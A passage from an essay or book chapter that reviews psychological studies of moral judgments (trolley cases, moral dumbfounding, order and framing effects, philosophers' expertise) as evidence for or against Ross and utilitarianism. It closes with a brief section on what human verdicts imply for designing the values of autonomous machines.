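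The last column comes from a later stage, when participants explained why they had rated two cases differently. The researchers accepted any real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. Participants usually gave one when the pair contrasted an action with an omission, but rarely when it contrasted a means with a side effect. In 22% of the explanations for these pairs, participants said they weren't sure how to justify their answers. In 17%, they denied any moral difference, although they had rated the cases differently. When the cases differed in physical contact, participants could often name the difference but were less willing to defend it. One admitted to being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

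Rawls wanted judgments that nobody had reached by consciously applying a principle, so verdicts about intention can still count when people can't state the principle behind them. Most people also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The verdicts about contact are harder to defend, because a judgment that people take back when they try to explain it is not a considered judgment. This gives some support to Singer's claim that we are partly reacting to something irrelevant in the footbridge case, and that support doesn't depend on Greene's brain scans.

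Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked about 5,000 people to judge train cases. To keep one answer from influencing the next, they compared only the first case each person judged. 89% approved of a passenger turning a train away from five people and toward one, but only 11% approved of a bystander shoving a heavy man in front of it. These two cases differ in several ways, so the researchers added a pair that were more alike. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch. Ned needs the train to hit a man to save the five, as in Singer's loop case, while Oscar only foresees that the train will hit a man. Here 56% approved of Ned's act and 72% of Oscar's.

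The gap shrinks from 78 percentage points to 16 when only intention differs. This suggests that something else, such as the shove, causes most of the reaction to the footbridge case. But features may interact, as Kagan warned, so we can't simply subtract one gap from the other. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which people found harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and used personal force on the victim.

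When people judged Ned and Oscar in the same session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. The researchers later contacted people who had judged just one of the two cases and whose answer fitted the distinction. After an average gap of 20 weeks, 33% of the 207 who replied approved of Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. Seeing the cases together may have led people to decide that the difference doesn't matter, or it may only have made them want to look consistent. If the first explanation is right, the distinction loses much of its support when people reflect on it, even though reflection is supposed to support considered judgments.

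The preference for indirect harm has also held up in a replication. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated a 2002 experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. People again thought it more moral to cause harm as a by-product than to cause it directly. The effect size was about 0.46, compared with 0.70 in the original. One of the reasons behind the preference was the probability of harm, which suggests that some participants didn't expect the two acts to have equally bad outcomes.

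### Is the act wrong, or is the agent to blame?

A survey's results also depend on which moral question it asks. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, wrote eight versions of each of eight stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn him, and whether he gets burned or happens to let go in time. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behavior was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings among a story's versions each factor explained.

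| | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the agent wanted | 21% | 13% |
| What actually happened | 3% | 22% |
| Interactions and error | 14% | 15% |

If people judge Martin the same way in the sugar case, they will think what he did was nearly as wrong as a successful poisoning, but they will blame him somewhat less than they would blame a real poisoner.

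These results are hard to explain with a theory of actual outcomes, because whether anyone got burned hardly affected how wrong the act seemed. A theory of expected outcomes fits better, since it can explain why Jenny's beliefs matter so much. The 21% for desire is harder to explain, because two welders who both expect a burn have the same expected outcome, even if only one of them wants it. A defender could suggest that readers expect the malicious welder to hold the torch there a little longer, but the stories don't mention that.

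Cushman also found that people blame a failed attacker *less* if the harm happens anyway through another cause than if it doesn't happen. On this pattern, people would blame Martin less if his friend died of something else that afternoon than if his friend lived. It is hard to think of a moral theory that would endorse this. Judgments of wrongness didn't show the effect, which is a good reason to ask about wrongness when testing a theory of right action.

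People can also think badly of a person without condemning the act. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when the agent's state of mind matters, including a 2013 study in which people thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they thought the killing was right. Thomson drew this distinction between evaluating acts and evaluating agents. When a survey's questions cover only the act, participants' answers may therefore include some disapproval of the person, because they have no other way to express it.

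The weight people give to intentions also varies with attention and age. Distracted people judge accidental harm more harshly, although they still recognize that it was an accident. Distraction doesn't change how they judge failed attempts. When deciding on a punishment, children generally go by outcomes rather than intentions until about age seven. Early experiments suggested that people care less about intentions when an act is disgusting, but later ones that matched the information about intent found no such difference.

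According to the review, people infer that an agent was more careless when the harm is severe, even if the agent behaved in exactly the same way. This is a problem for matched pairs in general, because readers who are told that two agents were equally careless may still change their minds after they see how each story ends.

### One life for one life

In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) used a case with equal outcomes and a single agent, as Ross's argument requires. John stands at a switch while a runaway trolley heads toward one workman, and he can send it toward another. Utilitarianism implies that he may do either. Each of five studies recruited 100 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of two questions.

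| Trolley's path | Other track | Question about switching | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five workmen | One workman | Is it acceptable? | 70% and 72% |
| Five workmen | One workman | Is it required? | 36% and 36% |
| Five workmen | Nobody | Is it required? | 92% |
| One workman | One workman | Is it acceptable? | 28% and 22% |
| One painting | One painting | Is it acceptable? | 60% |
| One workman | Five workmen | Is it acceptable? | 18% |

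(Two figures in a row come from two separate studies.)

About three quarters of the participants rejected swapping one life for another, as Kamm did in her case with five people on each track. People objected less strongly to swapping one painting for another, so a general dislike of meddling for no reason doesn't seem to explain the result.

A utilitarian can reply that when the outcomes for the workmen are equal, even a slight drawback to one option decides the matter. If readers imagine that John will have nightmares about throwing the switch, or that the police will question him, then utilitarianism also implies that he should not throw it.

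This reply doesn't help with the second row, where about two thirds of people denied that John must save five lives if one person would die as a result. For the reply to explain that answer, his nightmares would have to be as bad as four deaths. Participants were willing to call an action required, since 92% did so for the empty track. So the case with *unequal* outcomes is stronger evidence against utilitarianism, for the same reason that Ross increased the good on the other side until it exceeded any loss of trust.

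Sheskin and Baumard suggest that our moral psychology may have evolved to earn us a reputation for fairness, or to help us avoid condemnation by groups of bystanders. Singer would probably welcome either explanation, since neither requires our moral judgments to be true.

### A story written to be harmless

The harmless wrongs need a different sort of test. The best known is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) describes the original experiment before criticizing it. In the story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on summer vacation from college, decide to have sex. She is taking birth control pills and he uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

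Haidt's team interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia and challenged the reasons they gave. Some students mentioned inbreeding, but in the story the siblings had used two forms of birth control. If a student said that the siblings would get hurt, the interviewer replied that no harm was done. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose only from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the others said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, stubbornly keeping a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. He thought the judgment came from a flash of disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

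In this story, as in those of the voyeur and the napping intruder, someone does something forbidden and nobody is worse off. An intuitionist might welcome the result, because most people condemned a harmless act, and Ross would expect people to have no further reasons to give once they reach a basic duty. Singer could answer that we should distrust a verdict that comes from a flash of disgust. Both interpretations assume that the students believed the act was harmless.

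### What readers believed

Royzman and colleagues gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable they found its assurances, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 37 for the claim that they would never do it again, 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the four claims below 40.

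Next the team interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had, and 21 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer told them that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None changed their verdict, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards, they were dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

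When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm when answering. They had kept their beliefs throughout the interview, though it had changed what they were willing to say. Even among the seven students who had no objection to the siblings' behavior, five didn't believe that it would have no bad consequences.

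A third study followed 53 students over several weeks, and 68% of them condemned the siblings. To find out how many were truly dumbfounded, the researchers excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless and everyone who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it hurts nobody, since either view is a reason to condemn the siblings. This left 14 students, of whom only four had condemned them. After interviews, just one of the four still did so without being able to give a reason.

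This is a sensible way to count dumbfounded people, but it leaves out people who believe that an act is harmless and condemn it for breaking a norm. These are exactly the people critics of utilitarianism have in mind, and we can use the published figures to include them. Only 17 of the 53 students accepted that the siblings would suffer no bad consequences. Those 17 include the 14 students above, ten of whom approved of the act. So at most seven of the 17, or 41%, can have condemned an act that they believed was harmless, whereas 68% of the whole group condemned it. The numbers are small, and people who are relaxed about incest may also find it easier to believe that it went well, but these results still give intuitionists very little support.

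Of the students who called norm-breaking inherently wrong, 71% explained their view by appealing to bad consequences in general, which is closer to Hooker's theory than to Ross's.

### A risk that didn't come off

A reader can also accept that the siblings came to no harm and still think they took a stupid risk. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares them to a drunk driver who gets home safely. The story specifies what happened but leaves open what the siblings could have expected. A theory of expected outcomes can therefore imply that they acted wrongly, as it did for Martin.

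To test this idea, the researchers used a milder version of the story about first cousins, another about a woman who cooks and eats human flesh, and four others. In all six, people who thought harm was more likely also thought the act was more wrong, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. Correlations can't show which judgment comes first, so the last experiment manipulated the judgment of harm. Some of its 636 participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, while the rest read about three neutral ways things could have gone differently. Reading about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating of the cousins' act from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale, and that of the cannibalism from 6.11 to 6.46.

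Perceived risk therefore makes people condemn such acts more. But the effect was small, and the cannibalism scored above 6 without any reminder of what might have gone wrong. Disgust also correlated more strongly with wrongness than risk did (0.80 against 0.61 for the cousins in one sample). Nobody manipulated disgust, so we can't tell whether it caused the verdicts.

### In defense of dumbfounding

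McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that you based your judgment on it. In their example, two friends decide not to go swimming because it is too much effort. One of them then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and the other replies, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees that the crowd is a reason to stay at home, but it played no part in his decision. Similarly, the students who doubted that the siblings would be fine may have condemned them for some other reason, or for none.

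McHugh and colleagues found evidence of this in their first study, of 110 people. Of the 22 who said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 12 had also agreed with a principle or a doubt that was supposed to explain why people condemn them. Their revised count excluded people only if they agreed with a reason and had also mentioned it when they first explained their verdict. With a further check in the later studies, 7% of 110 people, 9% of 111 and 14% of 502 still condemned the siblings and admitted they couldn't think of a reason.

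McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied a principle about harm consistently. Participants said whether it is wrong for two people to do something that could harm either of them, and whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. In the study with 111 people, only one gave consistent answers. The researchers conclude that a general harm principle is unlikely to underlie moral judgments. But this test seems too strict. A person can care a great deal about harm and still accept boxing because the boxers agreed to it or because people enjoy watching it, and a utilitarian would reason in much the same way.

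Dumbfounding therefore probably exists, but even its defenders find it in only a small minority of people. This gives little support to either Ross or Singer. Most people who condemn the siblings give a reason, often one involving harm.

### Is every wrong a perceived harm?

Some psychologists go further and argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. In a book quoted by Deseret News (2025), Kurt Gray writes that "all people judge acts as wrong based on how harmful they feel". *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2025) reviews the evidence for this view. Gray and Pratt think moral disagreements between cultures and political groups are largely about what is harmful. People everywhere build their perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but culture affects where they see harm.

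*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* gives the example of some Brahmins in India who believe that an impure act after someone's death can condemn the dead person to purgatory. The act looks like a harmless breach of etiquette to a Western psychologist, but anyone who shares the belief thinks it can harm the dead person.

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, an earlier defense of the view, Schein and Gray (2017) describe the main alternative, Haidt's account that people first decide an act is wrong and then see harm in it to justify themselves. Gray and two colleagues reported in 2014 that people quickly and automatically infer harm in supposedly victimless wrongs. For instance, someone who thinks masturbation is immoral may come to believe that it causes blindness.

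How to interpret the test depends on which judgment comes first. If people condemn the siblings because they expect harm, they are judging an act they believe has a bad outcome, and a utilitarian can agree with them. If they expect harm because they already condemn the siblings, the expectation doesn't explain the verdict, and utilitarians still have to address it. The experiment with the cousins shows that thoughts of harm can increase condemnation, but both processes may occur, even in the same person.

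Utilitarians shouldn't take Gray's theory as support for their own, even if he is right. Schein and Gray define harm as something an intentional agent does to another mind, so the agent's intention is part of the harm. Utilitarians count any loss of well-being as harm, whether it is caused by a murderer or a falling tree. For people who rejected swapping one workman's life for another's, the two losses were equal in the utilitarian sense, but most of them still thought it mattered whether John caused the death.

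### Which cases survive disbelief?

Readers who silently reject a stipulation judge a different case from the one described. If a survey describes a secret act as harmless but a reader thinks it might go wrong, he can condemn it for the risk, which is consistent with utilitarianism.

Philosophers may be better at taking a story as given, since they get more practice, but there are reasons to doubt it. Royzman and colleagues describe an experiment from 1980 in which people read made-up cases suggesting that risk-taking made someone a better or worse firefighter. Even after the experimenters told them that the evidence was worthless, they kept judging as if the link were real. The students in the sibling interviews didn't notice the conflict between their answers until somebody pointed it out. A philosopher who imagines an undiscoverable voyeur may also miss such a conflict, with nobody there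 to point it out.

Disbelief does less damage when it affects both cases equally, but that is hard to arrange. Hauser and colleagues collected 597 explanations from people who would turn the train but not shove the man. They set aside 267 because people had left them blank or added assumptions of their own. One such assumption, that a man's body can't stop a train, gives readers a reason to object to the shove but not to the turn.

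Here, though, we can calculate how much the doubt could explain. If the shove has a probability *p* of stopping the train, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − *p*), which is less than the five from doing nothing whenever *p* is above 20%. A reader who thinks the shove has an even chance of working expects 3.5 deaths, more than the one from turning the train but fewer than the five from doing nothing. So mild doubt can explain why people like the shove less than the turn. It can't explain why 89% rejected the shove, unless most of them thought it had less than a 20% chance of working or expected some other serious harm.

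Cushman's welding stories avoid the problem in another way. They are easy to believe, since people do sometimes let go of a piece of metal just in time. The versions that differ only in what Jenny wants are especially useful, because readers don't have to imagine that some familiar danger has disappeared. A consequentialist could then reply only that readers expect more harm from someone who wants it, or that they are really judging Jenny's character. A survey could check both by asking readers directly.

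The promise cases are in between. The survey about Alice asked people to accept that nobody would ever find out which donation she made, and only a dollar was at stake. Any respondent who suspected that Becky might hear about it had a utilitarian reason to keep the promise. A researcher could address this the way Ross answered the argument from trust, by raising the second charity's minimum donation from $1,001 to $1,100 and then to $2,000, and could ask each person how much harm they think breaking the promise might still do. If people would keep the promise even when the extra good is greater than their own estimate of the harm, then disbelief doesn't explain their verdict.

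## How stable the verdicts are

A reader can accept everything a story stipulates and still give a different verdict if the wording changes or another story comes first. Rawls wanted considered judgments to be ones that other competent judges would also reach, and a verdict that depends on the order of the stories doesn't meet that condition very well.

We can measure how stable verdicts are by counting how many people switch from approving to disapproving, or by seeing how far their average rating moves, which can happen without anyone changing sides. But an argument from a matched pair depends on a comparison, so the most important measure is whether people still judge one act to be worse than the other. If new wording made everyone one point harsher about both acts, the gap between them would stay the same and the argument would be unaffected.

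### Which case comes first

Most experiments on the order in which cases are presented use the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, reported that order affected philosophers about as much as it did other people. Their larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged the switch case. Half also judged "Push", a version of the footbridge case, and the other half judged "Drop", in which the agent pulls a lever to open a trapdoor under the victim. Participants rated the actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

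| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The average rating for Switch fell a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad, while the rating for Push hardly changed. The gap between them was therefore about 2.0 points when Switch came first and about a third smaller, 1.3 points, when Push came first. These gaps are approximate because the averages for Switch include people who saw Drop.

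The share of people who gave both cases the same rating shows how many saw no difference at all.

| Pair | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Most people judged Push to be worse than Switch, whichever case they read first. Drop and Switch are better matched, since the agent pulls a lever in both and touches nobody, but the verdicts on this pair were less stable. 54% judged Drop to be worse when Switch came first, but only 30% did when Drop came first. So whether a majority distinguished between killing as a means and killing as a side effect depended here on which case people read first.

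Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found a stronger order effect with 50 people at the University of Göttingen. They placed three intermediate cases between the footbridge and the switch, so that each story differed only a little from the one before. Half the participants started with the footbridge and half with the switch, and everyone rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act. Pushing averaged 2.16 in both groups. Throwing the switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the number who approved fell from 17 out of 25 to 8 out of 25. The average gap between a person's two ratings was 1.92 in the group that started with the switch and 0.52 in the group that started with the footbridge. The smaller gap is about 2.4 standard errors above zero, so a small difference probably remains.

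Wiegmann and colleagues noticed the same lopsided pattern in earlier work. In one experiment from 2008, approval of flipping the switch fell from 94% to 78% when people judged the footbridge case first, while approval of pushing stayed just under 50%. This is awkward for utilitarians who want to use order effects against Ross, because the two verdicts move closer when people start to condemn flipping the switch, not when they start to approve of pushing. These people agree with utilitarians that the acts are morally alike, but they think both are wrong.

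People whose verdicts depend on the order of the cases aren't obviously making a mistake. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that someone who rejects pushing may justify it with a principle such as "You must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to the later cases, which is reasonable. People who judged the switch first couldn't revise that verdict in light of such a principle, because the computer didn't let them change an answer. In reflective equilibrium, they could. A fairer test would ask people for their verdicts after everyone has read the same stories.

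### Earlier cases and new ones

The order in which philosophers first encountered the cases may have shaped the debate. Singer's argument about the trolley verdicts assumes that most people approve of diverting the trolley in the loop case, where a man's body stops it. But approval varies widely: Hauser's team found 56%, while Peter Railton found 90% among 41 students in his introductory ethics class.

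Commenting on Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Mike Otsuka repeated his earlier suggestion that philosophers approve of turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case because she introduced it alongside the ordinary switch case. He had shown his own students the footbridge case first, then a looping variant of it, and in a show of hands most of those who gave an opinion rejected both. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. Otsuka's suggestion is plausible but unconfirmed.

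Railton's class also judged two new stories. In one, you wave five workers off the track, but a bystander misreads the signal, steps in front of the trolley and dies. In the other, you beckon a large man onto the track so that his body will stop the trolley. In the class, 87% approved of waving and 42% approved of beckoning. Railton thought trust might explain the difference, since most students said they would have less trust in a roommate who beckoned.

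McHugh, Francis and colleagues pointed out in *To beckon or not to beckon* (2024) that Railton had changed both the gesture and the role of the death. The man you beckon is a means to saving the five, while the death of the man who misreads your wave is a side effect. They wrote a means version and a side-effect version for each gesture and gave all four stories to 305 students at the University of Limerick. The gesture made no difference to the share who would act, but whether the death was a means or a side effect changed it by almost 60 percentage points.

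These students saw all four stories in random order, so they drew the distinction with the matching cases fresh in their minds. This supports the distinction much better than the result Hauser's team got, where hardly anyone judged Ned and Oscar differently in the same session. Part of the reason may be that beckoning, at least in Railton's version, lures a man to his death with a false signal, while Ned only throws a switch.

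In a second study, McHugh and colleagues asked 2,213 people about trolleys, buses, cars and escalators. They estimated with a statistical model that 79% of people would act when the death is a side effect and the agent uses no force. The share falls to 67% if the agent uses force, to 55% if the death is a means, and to 47% if both are true. When they analyzed each setting separately, whether the death was a means or a side effect made no reliable difference in the car stories. This distinction recurs with new people and new stories, but the size of the gap in one story is a poor predictor of its size in another.

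### The same facts in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem shows how easily wording can produce a difference in judgment. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of participants chooses between program A, which will save 200 people, and program B, which has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chooses between program C, under which 400 people will die, and program D, which has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that everyone will. A and C are the same program, as are B and D, but 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose C.

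In a sense, A and C are a perfect equal-outcome case, yet no philosopher concludes from it that A is morally better than C. So a difference between two verdicts is not enough to show a moral difference between two acts. We also need some reason to think people are responding to the acts and not to the description.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to their participants. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options gave the number who would "die", and 32% when they gave the number who would "be saved". The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. In one defense of these answers, the psychologist David Mandel argues that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would mean the two descriptions differ in meaning. If so, Schwitzgebel and Cushman would expect the same pattern in the second problem each person saw, but those answers were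 closer to an even split. They would also expect experts, who know how to read such problems, to show a smaller effect.

The disease problem is an extreme example. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same moral options. Among experiments that gave each description to a separate group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it to 0.22. Some other reported influences look weaker still. An earlier meta-analysis found that disgust, from things like bad smells in the room, had less effect than many psychologists had claimed.

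### Do philosophers do better?

Some philosophers argue that the instability of ordinary people's verdicts is irrelevant because trained philosophers' verdicts will be steadier. This argument, known as the expertise defense, compares philosophy to physics, where researchers don't worry about what the public thinks.

The evidence so far suggests that expertise doesn't make verdicts more stable. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, order effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise on it, or said they already had a stable opinion. Of the professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated their two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of greater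 stability.

Reflection didn't make the verdicts much more stable either. Half the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, and order affected them just as much. They were, however, less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% against 54%). This gives intuitionists some support, since it suggests that the distinction doesn't fade when people think about it. But these participants were also asked to consider "the different moral dimensions" of each story, which may have encouraged them to look for differences.

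Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make noises that will result in "the five swimmers being saved" or, in the other version, "the fisherman being killed". The wording had a statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. A version of the disease problem affected both groups. Across all five framings, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Neither group showed an effect of imagining oneself as the agent rather than an observer, although earlier researchers had reported this bias in philosophers.

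Horvath and Wiegmann accept that philosophers may have an advantage with some kinds of wording, but say that nobody can tell which kinds by reflection alone. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, goes further and calls this sort of expertise "largely a myth".

A defender could reply that an online survey tests the wrong skill. A philosopher who has written about trolleys for years has compared dozens of variants and knows which theories each one counts against, so we may learn little about that work from a quick reaction to two isolated paragraphs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have some sympathy for this, and wouldn't expect Thomson to change her mind about the trolley cases if she saw them in a different order. But they looked for a level of expertise that reduces the order effect and couldn't find one.

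### Do the differences survive in other countries?

Awad and colleagues (2020) analyzed answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases from 70,000 people in 42 countries. The level of approval varied widely between countries, but in all of them people approved most of throwing the switch, less of using the loop and least of pushing. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated an American experiment on force and intention in 45 countries. In every group of cultures, people objected more to harm that involved personal force. The finding that force matters more when the agent also intends the harm was clear in Western countries but uncertain elsewhere.

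So we can't infer from a survey of one country how many people in the world think it is permissible to throw the switch, but we can probably infer that they will judge it more favorably than pushing. A ranking that holds across countries doesn't show that the difference is morally important. Singer would expect the same ranking everywhere if it comes from our evolutionary past.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

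Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues from the size of framing effects that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. On average across the studies reviewed, about 80% of people's moral intuitions seemed not to change with the framing.

McDonald and colleagues object that this review missed many studies and that the 80% comes from a faulty inference. If 60% of one group approve of an act under one description, and 40% of another group approve under a different one, at least 20% of people must be sensitive to the wording. But the true share could be higher, because some people may shift in the opposite direction and cancel others out. Everyone could be sensitive, with 60% approving only under the first description and the other 40% only under the second. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects*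 that researchers also need to show the same person both versions, though people who notice the repetition may try to look consistent.

Even a correct average would hide an important difference between cases. The effect of a small push depends on how many people are close to the line between approving and disapproving. If opinions follow a bell curve, and the two descriptions push people equally far in opposite directions, the average effects from the meta-analysis would change the share who approve by these amounts:

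| How people divide without a push | Effect of 0.22 | Effect of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 9 points | 20 points |
| 77% to 23% | 7 points | 15 points |
| 95% to 5% | 2 points | 5 points |

Judgments that nearly everyone shares are therefore quite safe, which fits Demaree-Cotton's conclusion. But they seldom help philosophers decide between theories, because the theories usually agree about them. People are often divided about the cases where the theories disagree. According to Horvath, several critics now limit their challenge to unusual or far-fetched cases, partly to avoid casting doubt on all moral judgment. Smart's desert island case would probably count as far-fetched, unlike Bedke's case of a friend who needs help moving apartments.

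The middle row matches the survey about Alice's promise, in which 23% didn't share Ross's intuition. If her case is as sensitive to wording as the average one, a majority would still share the intuition even with the larger effect, about 69% under the less favorable description. But nobody seems to have tested this, and most of the experiments described here are about trolleys or epidemics, so verdicts on Alice's case could be much more or much less stable than verdicts on those.

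A rating can also weaken without reversing the verdict, which matters for reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, we are supposed to give up whichever we hold less firmly. If the order of the stories can make a firm verdict hesitant, it can also determine whether we give up the verdict or the principle.

### Are principles any steadier?

Singer and Huemer think we should rely less on verdicts about cases and more on abstract principles. But unstable verdicts support this only if our judgments about principles are more stable, and researchers have tested the stability of those judgments much less.

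In their first study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants at the end whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers said it was if they had seen the switch case before the footbridge case, but only 46% if they had seen the footbridge case first. Among those who also saw a pair of moral luck cases arranged to push their answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Everyone had read all the cases by then, so no group had information the others lacked. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers reach their verdicts first and then choose a principle to fit.

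This result didn't replicate in the follow-up, where 59% of philosophers accepted the principle after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers took that study under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. However, non-philosophers were more likely to accept the principle if they had read about a shove (60%) than a trapdoor (50%), though the victim dies as a means in both cases and shoving plays no part in the principle.

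Ross's safer argument rests on a claim about moral relevance, that a promise counts in favor of keeping it. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, ran experiments on intuitions of this general kind because some philosophers had speculated that framing might affect them less than it affects verdicts about what is permissible. If framing does affect them less, Ross's principle could be more secure than his verdict on 1,000 units against 1,001.

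None of these experiments tested the opposing principle, that acts with equally good outcomes have the same moral status. A simple test would be to ask one group whether they agree that "Only the results of an act matter" and another group whether they agree that "A promise counts for nothing apart from its results". Anyone who accepts the first sentence has to accept the second. If many more people agreed with the first than with the second, the principle would be open to the same objection as the verdicts it is supposed to replace.

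## Human verdicts as evidence for the values of machine agents

Designers of autonomous machines have to decide what those machines should do when breaking a promise would do slightly more good, or when one death would prevent four. Human verdicts on such cases may be evidence of what is right, as Ross believed. They are also evidence of what people will accept, which matters to designers even if the verdicts are mistaken.

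Suppose 80% of people say that a robot nurse must keep a trivial promise to a patient, even when breaking it would do a little more good. If Singer is right, this answer may come from an inherited dislike of cheats, and it is weak evidence about what the nurse should do. But if a hospital ignores the 80%, patients may stop trusting its robots, and a utilitarian has to count that as a harm. A utilitarian could therefore build a robot that keeps its promises without accepting Ross's reason for keeping them, much as Hare recommended firm rules for people.

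An order effect makes a verdict weaker evidence of what is right. But a designer who wants to know how people will react to a machine still needs to know about the effect, because the public will encounter cases involving the machine in some order and under some description.

### Who people trust

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 2,086 participants in all, on how people see those who make typically consequentialist choices. Some stories were about sacrificing one person to save several, and others were about helping strangers instead of family. In one of these, Janet can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. Participants read what the protagonist chose and why, then rated her character and how good a friend, spouse, boss or political leader she would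 make.

In the sacrifice stories, participants consistently rated the person who refused to harm anyone as more moral and trustworthy, and they entrusted that person with more money in economic games. In stories like Janet's, the preference for the non-consequentialist was weaker. It held for friends and spouses but not for political leaders. If the same pattern applied to machines, people might want a household assistant to be loyal to them and a system that allocates hospital beds to be impartial.

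These were judgments of human beings, though, and people may have different expectations of machines. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people also distrust utilitarian moral advisors. People might therefore be somewhat suspicious of an artificial advisor before it gives any advice.

Everett and colleagues suggest that this kind of trust could explain why non-consequentialist intuitions are so common. If our ancestors preferred to cooperate with people who refused to sacrifice others, natural selection may have favored that refusal. Singer could use this as another debunking argument. But it also makes the verdicts better evidence about trust, because on this account their function is to earn it.

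Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, warn designers against confusing what people value with what is right. No valid argument leads from descriptions alone, such as "Many people find deception unethical", to a conclusion about how to act, such as "Lying is unethical". Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon began repeating racist remarks. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, but would then have to justify their sharing our bad values too.

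This is a good objection to simply copying the majority. It is less effective against Ross, who treats convictions as evidence. A thermometer reading doesn't entail the temperature either, but it is evidence of the temperature if we have reason to think the thermometer works. The designer needs a similar reason to trust moral verdicts, and the disputes about debunking and framing are largely about whether we have one.

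### Learning duties from ethicists

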